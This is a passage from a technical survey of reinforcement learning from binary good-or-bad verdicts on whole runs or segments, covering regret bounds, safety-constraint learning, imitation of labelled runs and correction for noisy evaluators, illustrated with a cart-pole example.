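| Score | Chance of "good" | Slope | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
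|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | about 230 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | about 12,000 |

The slope at a negative score is the same as at the positive score of equal size. Runs scoring 8 and 6 will almost certainly both get "good", so the label cannot show which was better. A learner whose runs all score −8 gets a "good" label about once in 3,000 runs.

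How much saturation matters depends on the goal. If the goal is only to get "good" labels, as in Chatterji and colleagues' setup, a learner that confuses a score of 4 with a score of 8 loses fewer than two of them per hundred runs. Saturation at the bottom of the curve is more serious, because the learner cannot identify which of its failures came closest to success. If the goal is the score itself, saturation is a problem at both ends.

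### What dividing a run into segments buys

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where each step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, and the goal is to maximise the expected total reward. Each run of H steps is divided into m segments of equal length, and the learner gets one binary label per segment. The label is "good" with probability σ(z), where z is now the segment's summed reward. When m = 1, the learner gets one label for the whole run.

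Because the goal is a plain sum of rewards, the best policy needs only the current state and the time step, which makes planning easy. Du and colleagues' algorithm fits the rewards by logistic regression, adds random noise to them and plans with the noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to large or continuous state spaces, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The number of features, d, then takes the place of the number of states. That matters for tasks with continuous states, like the cart, though someone would still have to find features that make the cart's physics linear in this sense.

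With known transition probabilities, the regret bounds are:

| Feedback on each segment | Work | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Du and colleagues | exp(H·r_max/2m) · √N · polynomial factors | exp((½ − c)·H·r_max/m) · √(\|S\|\|A\|mN), for any c between 0 and ½ |
| Binary label | Liu and colleagues | exp(H·r_max/2m) · √N · polynomial factors | exp(H·r_max/2m) · d√(mN) |
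| Summed reward | Du and colleagues | \|S\|\|A\|√(HN) | √(\|S\|\|A\|HN) |
| Summed reward | Liu and colleagues | d√(HN) | d√(HN) |

An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm does no worse than the bound. A lower bound means that every algorithm does at least as badly as the bound on some tasks, once N is large enough. Liu and colleagues' lower bound for binary labels also requires r_max to be at least ½. The exponential factor appears in both the upper and lower bounds for binary labels, so no algorithm can remove it in the worst case.

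The factor of exp(H·r_max/(2m)) comes from the slope of the curve. The error in an estimated score is proportional to one over the square root of the slope, and a segment's score can reach H·r_max/m, where the slope is about exp(−H·r_max/m).

Suppose that r_max is 0.04 for the cart, so that the best 200-step run scores 8. Taking c close to zero, the part of Du and colleagues' lower bound that depends on m is exp(4/m)·√m:

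| Segments per run | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(4/m)·√m | 55 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this figure. Cutting each run in half therefore reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 27, but requires two labels per run instead of one. Further cuts help much less, and beyond eight segments the bound rises again. A very short segment has a score near zero, so its label is close to a coin flip, and the randomness in the evaluator's labels is independent across segments.

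Du and colleagues tested their binary algorithm on a simulated task with nine states, five actions and 100 steps per run. They drew the labels from the logistic formula and varied the number of segments, m, from 1 to 100, with 20 repetitions of 30,000 runs each. Regret fell rapidly as m rose. The test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. With their r_max of 0.5, the exponential factor is about 3.5 at m = 20 and 70 billion at m = 1, but regret could not grow that much because no learner could lose more than 100 units of reward per run.

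If the learner sees summed rewards instead of binary labels, dividing the run into more segments barely helps. Each observation covers fewer steps, and adding up the segments to judge a whole policy gives the same total with the same noise. This suggests that the exponential factor in this model comes from converting a large score into one bit through a curve that flattens out, rather than from waiting until the end of the run for feedback.

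Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut each run, even after seeing it. Their bound is smallest when the segments are of equal length, because a segment's contribution to it grows exponentially with its length. For the cart with a maximum score of 8, two equal halves contribute a total of 113 to the relevant sum, while a quarter and three quarters contribute 415 (10 and 405).

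I would be careful about applying this advice to human evaluators. The bound allows every step to be worth r_max, and the model assumes the evaluator can judge each segment by its own summed reward. But a backswing of the cart can look like a mistake when seen alone. It may be better to cut the run where swinging up ends and balancing begins, even if the pieces are unequal.

### Limits that do not depend on the logistic curve

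*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does not assume a logistic curve. The learner gets one number per run, which on average equals the run's total reward, with that total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A good-or-bad verdict fits this model if the probability of "good" equals the sum of contributions from each step. The rewards can be any functions in a class the learner knows, so they need not be linear.

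One condition for efficient learning is called coverability. It holds with constant C if, for each step of the run, there is a single distribution over states and actions such that no policy's probability of visiting any state–action pair at that step is more than C times the probability the distribution assigns to that pair. The smallest such C is the coverability coefficient, C_cov. It is small when different policies tend to visit the same states and actions, and large when they tend to visit different ones.

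If C_cov is small, about

C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

runs are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, where d measures the size of the function classes. This is at most about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with a reward after every step. The function classes must contain the true rewards and values, and must also be rich enough to represent the result of planning one step backwards from any function in the class.

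The algorithm fits the rewards and the long-term values together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and planning with it afterwards can fail for good. In their example, a run has two steps and only the second action matters:

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
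| Wrong model | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that starts with the wrong model prefers action 2 and observes a total of 0.39, as its model predicts. It never tries action 1, so further data never corrects the mistake. The loss is only 0.01 here, and the proof assumes that the learner chooses the wrong model when both fit equally well. Still, the example shows that a reward model can predict every label correctly while dividing the credit wrongly.

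When coverability is poor, the gap between one label per run and one reward per step can be exponential, even for runs of two steps. In Chen and colleagues' construction, the learner has to find a hidden direction v among many directions in d-dimensional space. Its first action is to guess a direction a, which also becomes the next state. The first reward rises with a·v, a measure of how closely the guess points along v, and includes a small bonus if the guess is exactly right. The second reward falls with a·v by the same amount, so the a·v terms cancel in the total.

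A learner that gets a reward after each step finds out how close every guess was and needs only about d²/ε² runs. With one binary label per run, the right guess is labelled "good" with probability 7/9, and every wrong guess with probability 2/3, however close it was. The learner can therefore only try the directions one by one, and for d = 100 the construction allows more than 600 million of them. The cart's learner has a similar problem early in training, when every verdict is "bad".

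In all of these settings, the learner chooses its own runs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) instead studies learning from a fixed set of labelled runs that another policy produced. Each of a run's H steps has a reward between 0 and 1, and the label is a number between 0 and H whose average is the run's total reward. About C·H⁴/ε² runs are enough to learn a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best policy's, where C is the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state–action pair to how often the data-collecting policy did.

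They also prove that some tasks require about H⁴/ε² runs, even when the environment is deterministic, there are only two actions and C is at most 2. An earlier lower bound for learning with a reward at every step is H³/ε². So in the worst case, having one label per run instead of H rewards multiplies the number of runs needed by at most about H, which is 200 for the cart.

This is consistent with the finding that, for summed rewards, it hardly matters how many pieces the feedback comes in, because the two results assume different noise. Du and colleagues' total contains H small independent errors, so its variance grows in proportion to H. Ren and Xie allow any label with the right average, including one that is always either 0 or H, whose variance can grow in proportion to H².

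Ren and Xie's most discouraging result concerns runs that are judged good only if every step succeeds, rather than by a sum over steps. They construct a family of deterministic tasks of this kind in which any learner needs at least 2^(H−2) labelled runs to get its expected shortfall below 1/8, which is about 262,000 runs for H = 20. The labels contain no errors, but almost every run in the dataset fails somewhere, and a "bad" label does not show where. The data cover every individual action well (C is again at most 2) but hardly ever contain a complete sequence of correct actions.

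The cart's standard is of this type, since the pole has to stay within 12 degrees at each of the last 60 steps. The cart is still easier than the hard cases because its physics is smooth, so similar forces have similar effects. A dataset with a fair number of successful runs would also give the learner complete sequences to work from. But a dataset of only failures would be nearly useless for learning to meet this standard, even if every label were correct.

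Ren and Xie use two coefficients to measure how far a given rule is from this worst case. The first is large if very different step-by-step rewards can produce nearly the same outcome labels, and the second is large if the differences between rewards get lost when the learner plans backwards from the end of the run. When both are moderate, a polynomial number of runs is enough. The theorem requires a known rule that builds the outcome step by step and combines the outcome so far linearly with what follows. Sums and products qualify, but a logistic curve applied to a sum does not.

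### Which results apply to fallible verdicts

| Work | What the learner sees | Does it cover binary verdicts on whole runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Total reward of each run | No |
| Chatterji and colleagues | One bit per run | Yes, if the chance of "good" is logistic in the score |
| Du and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | One bit or one total per segment | Yes, with m = 1 and binary labels, under the same logistic assumption |
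| Chen and colleagues | One number per run with the total reward as its average | Yes, if the chance of "good" is linear in the total reward |
| Ren and Xie | One number per run, from a sum or another known rule | Yes, if the chance of "good" is linear in the total reward, or under the all-steps-succeed rule |

None of these results covers an evaluator with fixed error rates p and q. The logistic model also makes labels random, but its errors occur mostly near the threshold. Those errors are useful because the share of "good" labels indicates how far a run is from the threshold.

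In this model, the guarantee gets weaker as the evaluator gets more accurate. An evaluator who never errs in applying the threshold corresponds to infinitely large weights, so κ is infinite and Chatterji and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. This is a limitation of the proof method, so it is not a reason to prefer careless evaluators. A learner could still find the threshold by comparing runs on either side of it, but it could no longer infer from the labels how far a run is from the threshold.

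Someone with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, by contrast, is as likely to reject a perfect run as a narrow success. If such mistakes come on top of the logistic curve, the probability of a "good" label becomes

Pr(y = 1 | τ) = p + (1 − p − q) · σ(z),

which levels off at 0.1 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. Besides raising the number of labels needed, this breaks the assumption behind the regression in step 1. An ordinary logistic regression treats a "bad" label on a run with a score of 8 as a 1-in-3,000 event, but this evaluator produces one in every five such runs. The regression can only account for them by shrinking the weights. If it saw nothing but runs of this kind, it would estimate their score at about 1.4 instead of 8.

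## From trajectory labels to a policy

Methods for real control tasks use neural networks and lose the regret guarantees. They use the label as the reward for the whole run, learn a score for each step from many labelled runs, or train the policy to copy runs labelled "good". In their basic forms, they all treat every label as correct.

### The label as the reward for the whole run

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that increases the expected reward. When the label y is the only reward, that direction is

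∇ Pr(y = 1) = E[ y · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ and the average is over runs of the current policy. The transition function drops out because it does not depend on θ, so the agent can estimate the average from its own runs without knowing any physics. After N labelled runs it makes the update

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

This is one step of gradient descent on the loss

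L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − b) · Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

Here α is the step size and b is a baseline, usually the recent share of "good" labels. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. If b is 0.45, a "good" label makes all 200 actions in the cart's run more likely with weight 0.55, and a "bad" label makes them less likely with weight 0.45.

A useless action in a good run therefore gets the same weight as the action that made the run good, and only averaging over many runs can distinguish them. Suppose that the agent pushes left or right with equal probability at each of the 200 steps, and that a separate parameter sets the log-odds at each step. Only one step affects the label. Pushing right there gives a 60% chance of a "good" label, and pushing left gives 40%. With b = 0.5, the average update is 0.05 for that step's parameter and zero for the other 199, but a single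 run moves every parameter up or down by 0.25. The squared length of the noise is about 200 × 0.0625 = 12.5 for one run, while the squared length of the signal is 0.0025. Averaging over about 5,000 runs makes the two equal. If the important step were known in advance, 24 runs would be enough.

The noise grows in proportion to the number of steps. Without a baseline, it would be twice as large in this example. The baseline b helps less early in training, when almost every label is "bad" and b is close to zero.

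A wrong label reverses the sign of the update for every action in the run. If p and q are the same for all runs, these mistakes multiply the average update by the label signal, 1 − p − q, which shrinks it without changing its direction. The agent therefore needs more runs to get as clear an update as it would from correct labels. With the cart's evaluator (p = 0.1, q = 0.2), it needs roughly twice as many when it succeeds half the time, three times as many when it succeeds in 10% of runs, and ten times as many when it succeeds in 2%, because most "good" labels are then false.

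A plain policy-gradient method uses each run for one update and then discards it, so the damage from any one mistake is short-lived. But if the evaluator tends to judge some kinds of failure as good, the average update can point the wrong way.

Learning from success labels alone can be hard. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained policy for a real robot arm, with a person giving a reward of 1 when the arm completed the task. With that reward alone, the arm improved at covering a knife with a cloth but not at picking up an object or opening a drawer. The fine-tuning algorithm also learns a value function, which normally reduces noise, so the plain update above would probably not have done better.

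### Fitting a reward to "good" and "bad" ratings

A learner can instead pool many labels to work out what each step is worth. The rating method of White and colleagues trains a reward model r̂(s, a), adds up its discounted rewards over a segment, and rescales the total to a score R̃ between 0 (the lowest in the dataset) and 1 (the highest). Their formula for the probability of each rating looks complicated, but with two classes it reduces to the logistic curve

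Pr(y = 1) = σ(k(R̃ − η)),

where k reflects how consistent the rater is. The loss is the usual cross-entropy,

L = −Σ [ y · log σ(k(R̃ − η)) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(k(R̃ − η))) ].

The algorithm sets the threshold η from the person's labels. It sorts the segments by predicted score and puts η where the number of segments above it equals the number that the person called good. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises r̂.

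Twenty people without expertise used the method with two classes to rate single segments of one to two seconds, and also made pairwise comparisons, with 30 minutes for each method. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. On two simulated robots, a swimmer and a running "cheetah", the agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Of the seven people who rated the cheetah, one person's ratings produced an agent with a reward below −10, while the agents trained on the others' ratings usually got more than 20.

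Two classes may be too few. When one of the researchers rated the cheetah using different numbers of classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues also point out that the loss does not train the model to distinguish between segments in the same class, and that learning can suffer when nearly all the ratings fall in one class, as they do when an agent mostly fails or mostly succeeds.

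Training on a wrong label shifts the predicted reward of every step in the segment in the same direction. The effect is strongest on clear cases. A "good" label on an obvious failure has about twice the effect of one on a borderline segment, because the model had assigned "good" a probability near zero. The mistake also stays in the dataset, so it affects the reward for every later run that passes through similar states, although correct labels on those states counteract it.

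A uniformly lenient rater does harm only if the leniency distorts the ranking of behaviours. The extra "good" labels lower the threshold η, but the agent maximises r̂ and never uses η.

### When one unsafe step spoils the run

Adding up rewards is the wrong model for a standard that a single step can violate. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies an agent that has a reward function for its task but has to learn from an evaluator what is unsafe. The evaluator watches a complete run and labels it piece by piece, or as a whole in simple tasks. A piece counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

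Let g(s, a) be the predicted probability that a step is safe. The probability that a whole piece is safe is then the product of g over its steps, and the likelihood loss is

L = −Σ [ y · Σₜ log g(sₜ, aₜ) + (1 − y) · log(1 − Πₜ g(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

with y = 1 for "safe". On long pieces the product collapses. If g is 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the product is less than one in a billion, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the last term:

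L_sur = −Σ [ y · Σₜ log g(sₜ, aₜ) + (1 − y) · Σₜ log(1 − g(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

This surrogate loss is never smaller than the original. In effect it gives every step the label of the piece it came from and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. Its best solution is

g*(s, a) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where the two counts say how often the step occurs in pieces with each label. If g* is below ½, the algorithm treats the step as unsafe and charges a cost of 1 for it. The policy then has to keep its total cost below a limit, which this method assumes is known.

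The classifier can label safe steps as unsafe. Suppose that hitting the end of the track is unsafe, that the cart does this in 60 of 100 runs, and that the evaluator gives one label per run. The cart's starting position occurs in all 100 runs, 60 of them unsafe, so g* is 0.4 and the algorithm treats the starting position as unsafe. This would not happen if the evaluator labelled ten-step pieces, because the cart rarely reaches the end of the track in its first ten steps. Chirra and colleagues show that only single-step pieces are guaranteed to remove the error.

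If the labels are correct, the algorithm errs only on the side of caution. An unsafe step can occur only in unsafe pieces, so the algorithm never classifies it as safe. Any policy that meets the limit on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost.

Wrong labels weaken this guarantee, though a low rate of random errors does not break it. With the cart's error rates, "safe" as the good label and enough data, an unsafe step gets g* = p = 0.1, still well below ½. However, the algorithm now treats a safe step as unsafe if more than 43% of the pieces that contain it are truly unsafe, instead of 50%. The guarantee fails altogether for a hazard that the evaluator overlooks more than half the time, because the algorithm then treats that hazard as safe wherever it occurs.

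### Rewarding what successful runs have in common

Tsao and colleagues' remedy for sparse rewards, success visitation matching, trains a very similar classifier. It estimates u(s, a), the probability that a step comes from a successful run and not a failed one, and adds a bonus to the success label:

reward = y at completion + λ · clip( log [ u / (1 − u) ] ).

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus, and clipping keeps the bonus between −β and β at each step. The classifier gives the successful runs and the failed runs equal total weight, however many there are of each. The cart's starting position is equally common in both groups, so u is ½ there and the bonus is zero, which avoids the mistake that the safety classifier makes.

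Tsao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with countably many states and actions, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the original one. On the real arm, the bonus raised success above 80% on all three tasks, including the two where the success label alone had failed. In simulation, where a program supplied the labels, the bonus roughly halved the number of steps that a large pretrained robot model needed to reach 90% success.

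The proof depends on correct labels because it uses the fact that a step that once led to success can do so again. After a false positive, repeating the misjudged run can earn the maximum bonus at every step, until "bad" labels on the repeats lower the bonus. Otherwise, random errors shrink the bonus but don't reverse it. Suppose the cart succeeds in 10% of runs and a certain step is ten times as common in truly good runs as in truly bad ones. Before scaling, the step's bonus would be 2.3 with perfect labels and about 1.5 with labels from the cart's evaluator.

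One experiment by Tsao and colleagues comes close to a test of false negatives. To see whether negative examples matter, they put successful runs among the failures in the classifier's training data. The more successful runs they put there, the more slowly the agent learned.

### TraCeS

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) returns to the product that Chirra and colleagues abandoned and makes it trainable. The agent again has a reward function for its task and uses the labels only to learn what is unacceptable, but it is no longer given the limit. The method assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable whatever happens later.

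A recurrent neural network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a short summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor fₜ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the run is still acceptable after step t is

P̂ₜ = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₜ,

and the network learns by cross-entropy on the labels,

L = −Σ [ y · log P̂ + (1 − y) · log(1 − P̂) ].

To keep training stable, the program adds up log fₜ instead of multiplying the factors, and keeps each log fₜ at or above −7. A factor near 1 means the step changed little. A sharp drop marks the step that probably caused the rejection.

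Each step then gets the cost −log fₜ. Low and colleagues want at least a share d of runs, normally 90%, to be acceptable. They enforce this by requiring the average total cost to be at most −log d, or 0.105. This is stricter than the original aim. If the network gives 95% of runs a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.01, the average probability is 95%, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

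Training alternates between the network and the policy:

1. The agent runs its current policy and stores the runs.
2. The algorithm picks the runs whose total cost the network is least sure of, relative to the size of that cost.
3. The evaluator labels these runs, and they join a store of all earlier labelled runs.
4. The network trains again on the whole store.
5. The network assigns a cost to each step of the latest runs, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy. This is a policy-gradient method with a penalty on cost, which it raises while the average cost is above the limit.

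Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated tasks, such as running as fast as possible under a speed limit. The evaluator was a program that labelled a run unacceptable once its total hidden cost passed 25. It judged the run so far every 5 or 20 steps instead of once per run, so a 1,000-step run judged every 20 steps received about 50 labels. The network also trained on an existing set of labelled runs before the policy started learning.

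The final TraCeS policies kept their average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, using between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs. A simpler model, which learned a cost for each step and a threshold, exceeded 25 on seven tasks. Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the threshold, exceeded 25 on only one of the eight tasks where it could be run, but earned less reward than TraCeS on six. On one task its average cost was 1.6 when 25 was allowed, as one would expect from a method that overestimates costs.

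The results were worse with a single label at the end of each run. After 5,000 labelled runs, the average cost was below the limit on two of the four tasks, slightly above it on one (26.6), and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, the simulated cheetah. With frequent labels, 1,000 runs had been enough to stay below the limit on all four tasks. Those runs had 40,000 to 50,000 labels in total, however, so single labels were less useful per run but not obviously less useful per label.

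#### Wrong labels in TraCeS

Low and colleagues also flipped labels at random, with 1,000 labelled runs per test. Each cell gives the average cost, which should be at most 25, and then the reward:

| Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 / 2,522 | 18.0 / 1,426 | 23.0 / 494 | 21.4 / 566 |
| 5% | 15.9 / 2,607 | 33.9 / 1,344 | 21.0 / 469 | 17.8 / 544 |
| 10% | 24.4 / 2,293 | 27.3 / 1,373 | 18.8 / 364 | 11.7 / 532 |
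| 20% | 17.2 / 2,346 | 49.0 / 1,310 | 25.8 / 310 | 27.4 / 457 |

They conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise. That seems fair for three of the four tasks, but on Hopper the policy exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels flipped. At 20%, policies exceeded it on three of the four tasks, and results varied widely between repetitions.

The test is also easier than one where each run has a single label that may be wrong. It flipped each of a run's many labels independently, and since violations are permanent, a sequence such as good, good, bad, good, good has to contain a mistake. The network cannot represent a recovery from a violation, so it smooths out isolated errors. When a run has only one label, given at the end, there are no neighbouring labels to show that it is wrong.

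As with ratings, a wrong label stays in the store and distorts the cost of similar steps in later runs. Wrong labels can also make the constraint impossible to satisfy. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a share q of good runs, a perfectly trained network gives even a flawless run a probability of only 1 − q. With q = 0.2, the flawless run has a cost of 0.22, above the limit of 0.105. The penalty then keeps rising, and the agent gives up more and more reward. This may partly explain why the reward on AntRun fell from 494 to 310. Low and colleagues attribute the loss to the network's greater uncertainty, which makes the constraint stricter.

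In a small trial, an agent learned to control HalfCheetah from a person's binary labels on whole runs, without the ordinary reward. The task was to avoid falling for 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs in each of three repetitions, TraCeS stayed upright in 67% of test runs (20 of 30), Chirra and colleagues' method in 50% (15 of 30), and the simpler model in 33% (10 of 30). With so few test runs, the gap between the first two could easily be luck. The researchers did not measure how often the person was wrong, but this is one of the few experiments that train a control policy on one human verdict per run.

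### Copying good runs and avoiding bad ones

It is also possible to skip rewards and costs and train the policy on the labelled runs themselves. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, start from behavioural cloning, which makes the actions in a set of demonstrations more likely. They add a term that makes the actions in bad runs less likely, and maximise

λ · E_good[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] − (1 − λ) · E_bad[ Σₜ φ(log π(aₜ | sₜ)) ].

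The function φ maps its input to a finite range. Without it, the algorithm could improve the objective forever by making one bad action less and less likely. A program labelled a run good if its reward was high enough and its cost low enough, and bad if it clearly failed on either count.

The ideal policy would reproduce the original policy's good runs in their original proportions and drop the bad ones. Such a policy may not exist, since two runs can pass through the same states and differ only by chance. In simulated navigation tasks, copying only the good runs earned high rewards but exceeded the cost limit, and training on the full objective produced policies that were either unsafe or earned low rewards. Hoang and colleagues got better results by training a classifier to recognise steps from bad runs and using its output as a reward, much as success visitation matching does. This version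 did worse when it was given only good or only bad runs.

When the agent copies runs labelled "good", a false positive turns a failed run into a demonstration, with all 200 actions presented as correct. If the policy could copy the "good" runs perfectly, its new success rate would be the share of "good" labels that are right. For the cart's evaluator and a policy that succeeds in 10% of runs, that is 47%. If the person labels a fresh batch from the new policy and the agent copies again, the rate rises to 88%, and another round raises it to 98%. Each round multiplies the odds of success by (1 − q)/p, which is 8 here.

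Repeated copying can thus overcome a lot of random error, as long as the agent uses fresh labels and drops the old runs. It fails when the person's errors favour one kind of failure. If the person labels a trick as good 90% of the time and real successes as good only 80% of the time, every round makes the trick more common relative to success.

### Asking the policy for a good run

Copying only the good runs throws away most of the data. A policy can learn from all of it if it takes the label as an extra input, π(a | s, ℓ), where ℓ is the label of the run that the action came from. Training minimises

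L = −E[ log π(a | s, ℓ) ],

and afterwards the user sets ℓ to "good". Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, do this for robot arms, with four quality levels instead of two. A program measures some property of each successful run, such as its speed, and the level is the quarter of the dataset that the run falls into. The robot then makes new runs at the top level. The program adds the successful ones to the dataset, recomputes every level, and trains a new policy from scratch.

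None of these labels came from people. They also rank successes against each other rather than separating successes from failures. When Kang and colleagues added failed runs as low-quality examples, performance got worse, so the method may not carry over directly to good-or-bad verdicts.

If a person gives the verdicts, a false positive would teach the policy to treat some failures as "good". A policy that learned the data perfectly would, when asked for "good" behaviour, succeed exactly as often as the "good" labels are right, just as in copying. Kang and colleagues can recompute every label at each round because a formula produces them. A person would have to watch all the old runs again, so their mistakes would normally stay in the data.

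#### Whole-run labels against segment labels

Kang and colleagues also compared labels for whole runs with labels for short windows around each decision. The quality in question was the speed of the arm. They graded each window only against others from the same stage of the task, since some stages are naturally slower. After nine rounds of new data, the results on two simulated tasks were:

| Labels | Success on Square (one arm) | Speed on Square | Success on Transport (two arms) |
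|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 84.3% | 6.08 mm per step | 13.3% |
| Window | 48.0% | 4.80 mm per step | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 5.07 mm per step | 4.0% |

They trained each version only once. With 300 test runs per round, chance in testing cannot explain the 36-point gap on Square, but another training run might have produced a different gap.

The experiment does not contradict the theorems showing that cutting a run into segments can exponentially reduce the number of runs needed, because their assumptions do not hold here. In Du and colleagues' model, the goal is the sum of the segments' values, so an agent that improves every segment must improve the whole. Fast arm movements do not add up to a completed task in this way. Kang and colleagues suggest that their policy could raise its local score without getting closer to finishing.

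In the theory, segments also have an advantage because labels on long runs saturate, meaning that nearly every run gets the same verdict. Quartile labels cannot saturate, because each level always contains a quarter of the runs. The learner in the theory plans a whole run by adding up what it infers about the segments, whereas a policy that takes the label as an input imitates the behaviour that received that label.

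The frequent labels in TraCeS avoid part of this problem, since each one applies to the whole run so far rather than a fragment. But more labels did not always help. When Low and colleagues labelled less often, every 100 steps instead of every 20, with the same number of runs, costs rose above the limit on two of four tasks, but on Ant the policy earned more reward at a lower cost. A person who divides the cart's run into parts would probably do best to ask at each point whether the run is still on course.

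## Correcting labels when the error rates are known

The methods described so far treat every label as correct. If the evaluator's false-positive rate p and false-negative rate q are known, a learner can replace each label with a number that equals the correct label on average. This number is easy to derive, but it is much less clear that using it improves the policy.

### An unbiased label

For a run whose true label is y*, the evaluator's label y has the average

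E[y | y*] = p + (1 − p − q) · y*.

Subtracting p and dividing by the label signal gives a corrected label ŷ that averages to the true one:

ŷ = (y − p) / (1 − p − q), so E[ŷ | y*] = y*.

For the cart's evaluator (p = 0.1, q = 0.2), a "good" label becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and a "bad" label becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. Both averages come out right:

- On a truly good run, 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1.
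- On a truly bad run, 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0.

The corrected labels are right only on average over many runs, because the correction does not identify which labels are mistaken. A failed run that the person called good now counts as 1.286, up from 1. If 45 runs in 100 get a "good" label, the corrected labels average 0.5, the agent's true success rate. This average is useful for deciding when to stop training, since even a perfect policy would get "good" labels on only 80% of its runs.

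Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this correction from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, in work that first appeared in 2018. They also extended it to rewards with more than two levels. Let C be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the agent observes level j when the true level is i, and let R be the list of true levels. The corrected values are then

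R̂ = C⁻¹ R.

With two levels, the determinant of C is (1 − p)(1 − q) − pq = 1 − p − q, which is the label signal. C therefore has an inverse only if the label signal is not zero.

### What the noise costs

Noise shrinks the gaps between policies to 0.7 times their true size, and the correction restores them. But the correction also magnifies the random variation in the labels by the same factor, so the learner still needs about 1 / 0.7², or roughly twice, as many labels as it would without noise when the policies succeed about half the time. Wang and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. Their bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1 / det(C)² with corrected rewards.

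The last column below compares the number of labels needed with the number needed from an evaluator who makes no mistakes, for an agent that succeeds in half of its runs.

| p | q | Label signal | "Good" becomes | "Bad" becomes | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1 | 11 times |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | 99 times |
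| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | undefined | no number is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −4 | 6 | 99 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.14 | 1.29 | 2 times |

When the signal is negative, the correction turns "good" into a punishment and "bad" into a reward. An evaluator who is usually wrong is therefore as useful as one who is usually right, provided the learner knows which it has. Relying on this is dangerous when the signal is near zero, because a small error in the estimates can reverse its sign. If p and q add up to 0.95 but their estimates add up to 1.05, the learner multiplies every label by −20 and trains the agent to fail.

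### Why the correction often changes nothing

The corrected label ŷ is a linear function of y. If p and q are the same for every trajectory, the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, so the policy with the highest average corrected label is also the policy with the highest share of "good" labels.

The same holds for the policy gradient. The shift adds a constant to every run's reward, which, like subtracting a baseline, does not change the average update. The rescaling multiplies the average update by 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 without changing its direction.

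If the baseline is the average label in the batch, the corrected and uncorrected weights are proportional for every run, not just on average. When 45% of the labels in a batch are "good", the uncorrected weights are 0.55 for "good" runs and −0.45 for "bad" ones. The correction changes the average label to 0.5, so the weights become 1.286 − 0.5 = 0.786 and −0.143 − 0.5 = −0.643. Both are 1.43 times the old weights, so raising the step size by 43% without correcting the labels would give the same update.

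Even that difference often disappears, because many algorithms divide the weights in a batch by their standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. Adam, the optimiser used to train most neural networks, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which has nearly the same effect.

Errors in the estimates of p and q therefore do little harm here. They change the line's slope and intercept, but the average update still points the same way as long as the slope has the right sign. This robustness is not much of an advantage, since a learner that assumed p = q = 0 would have it too.

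### Where it can still help

The argument holds only if the reward enters the training objective on its own, once per run, and p and q stay the same throughout. Each of these conditions can fail.

#### Error rates that differ between runs

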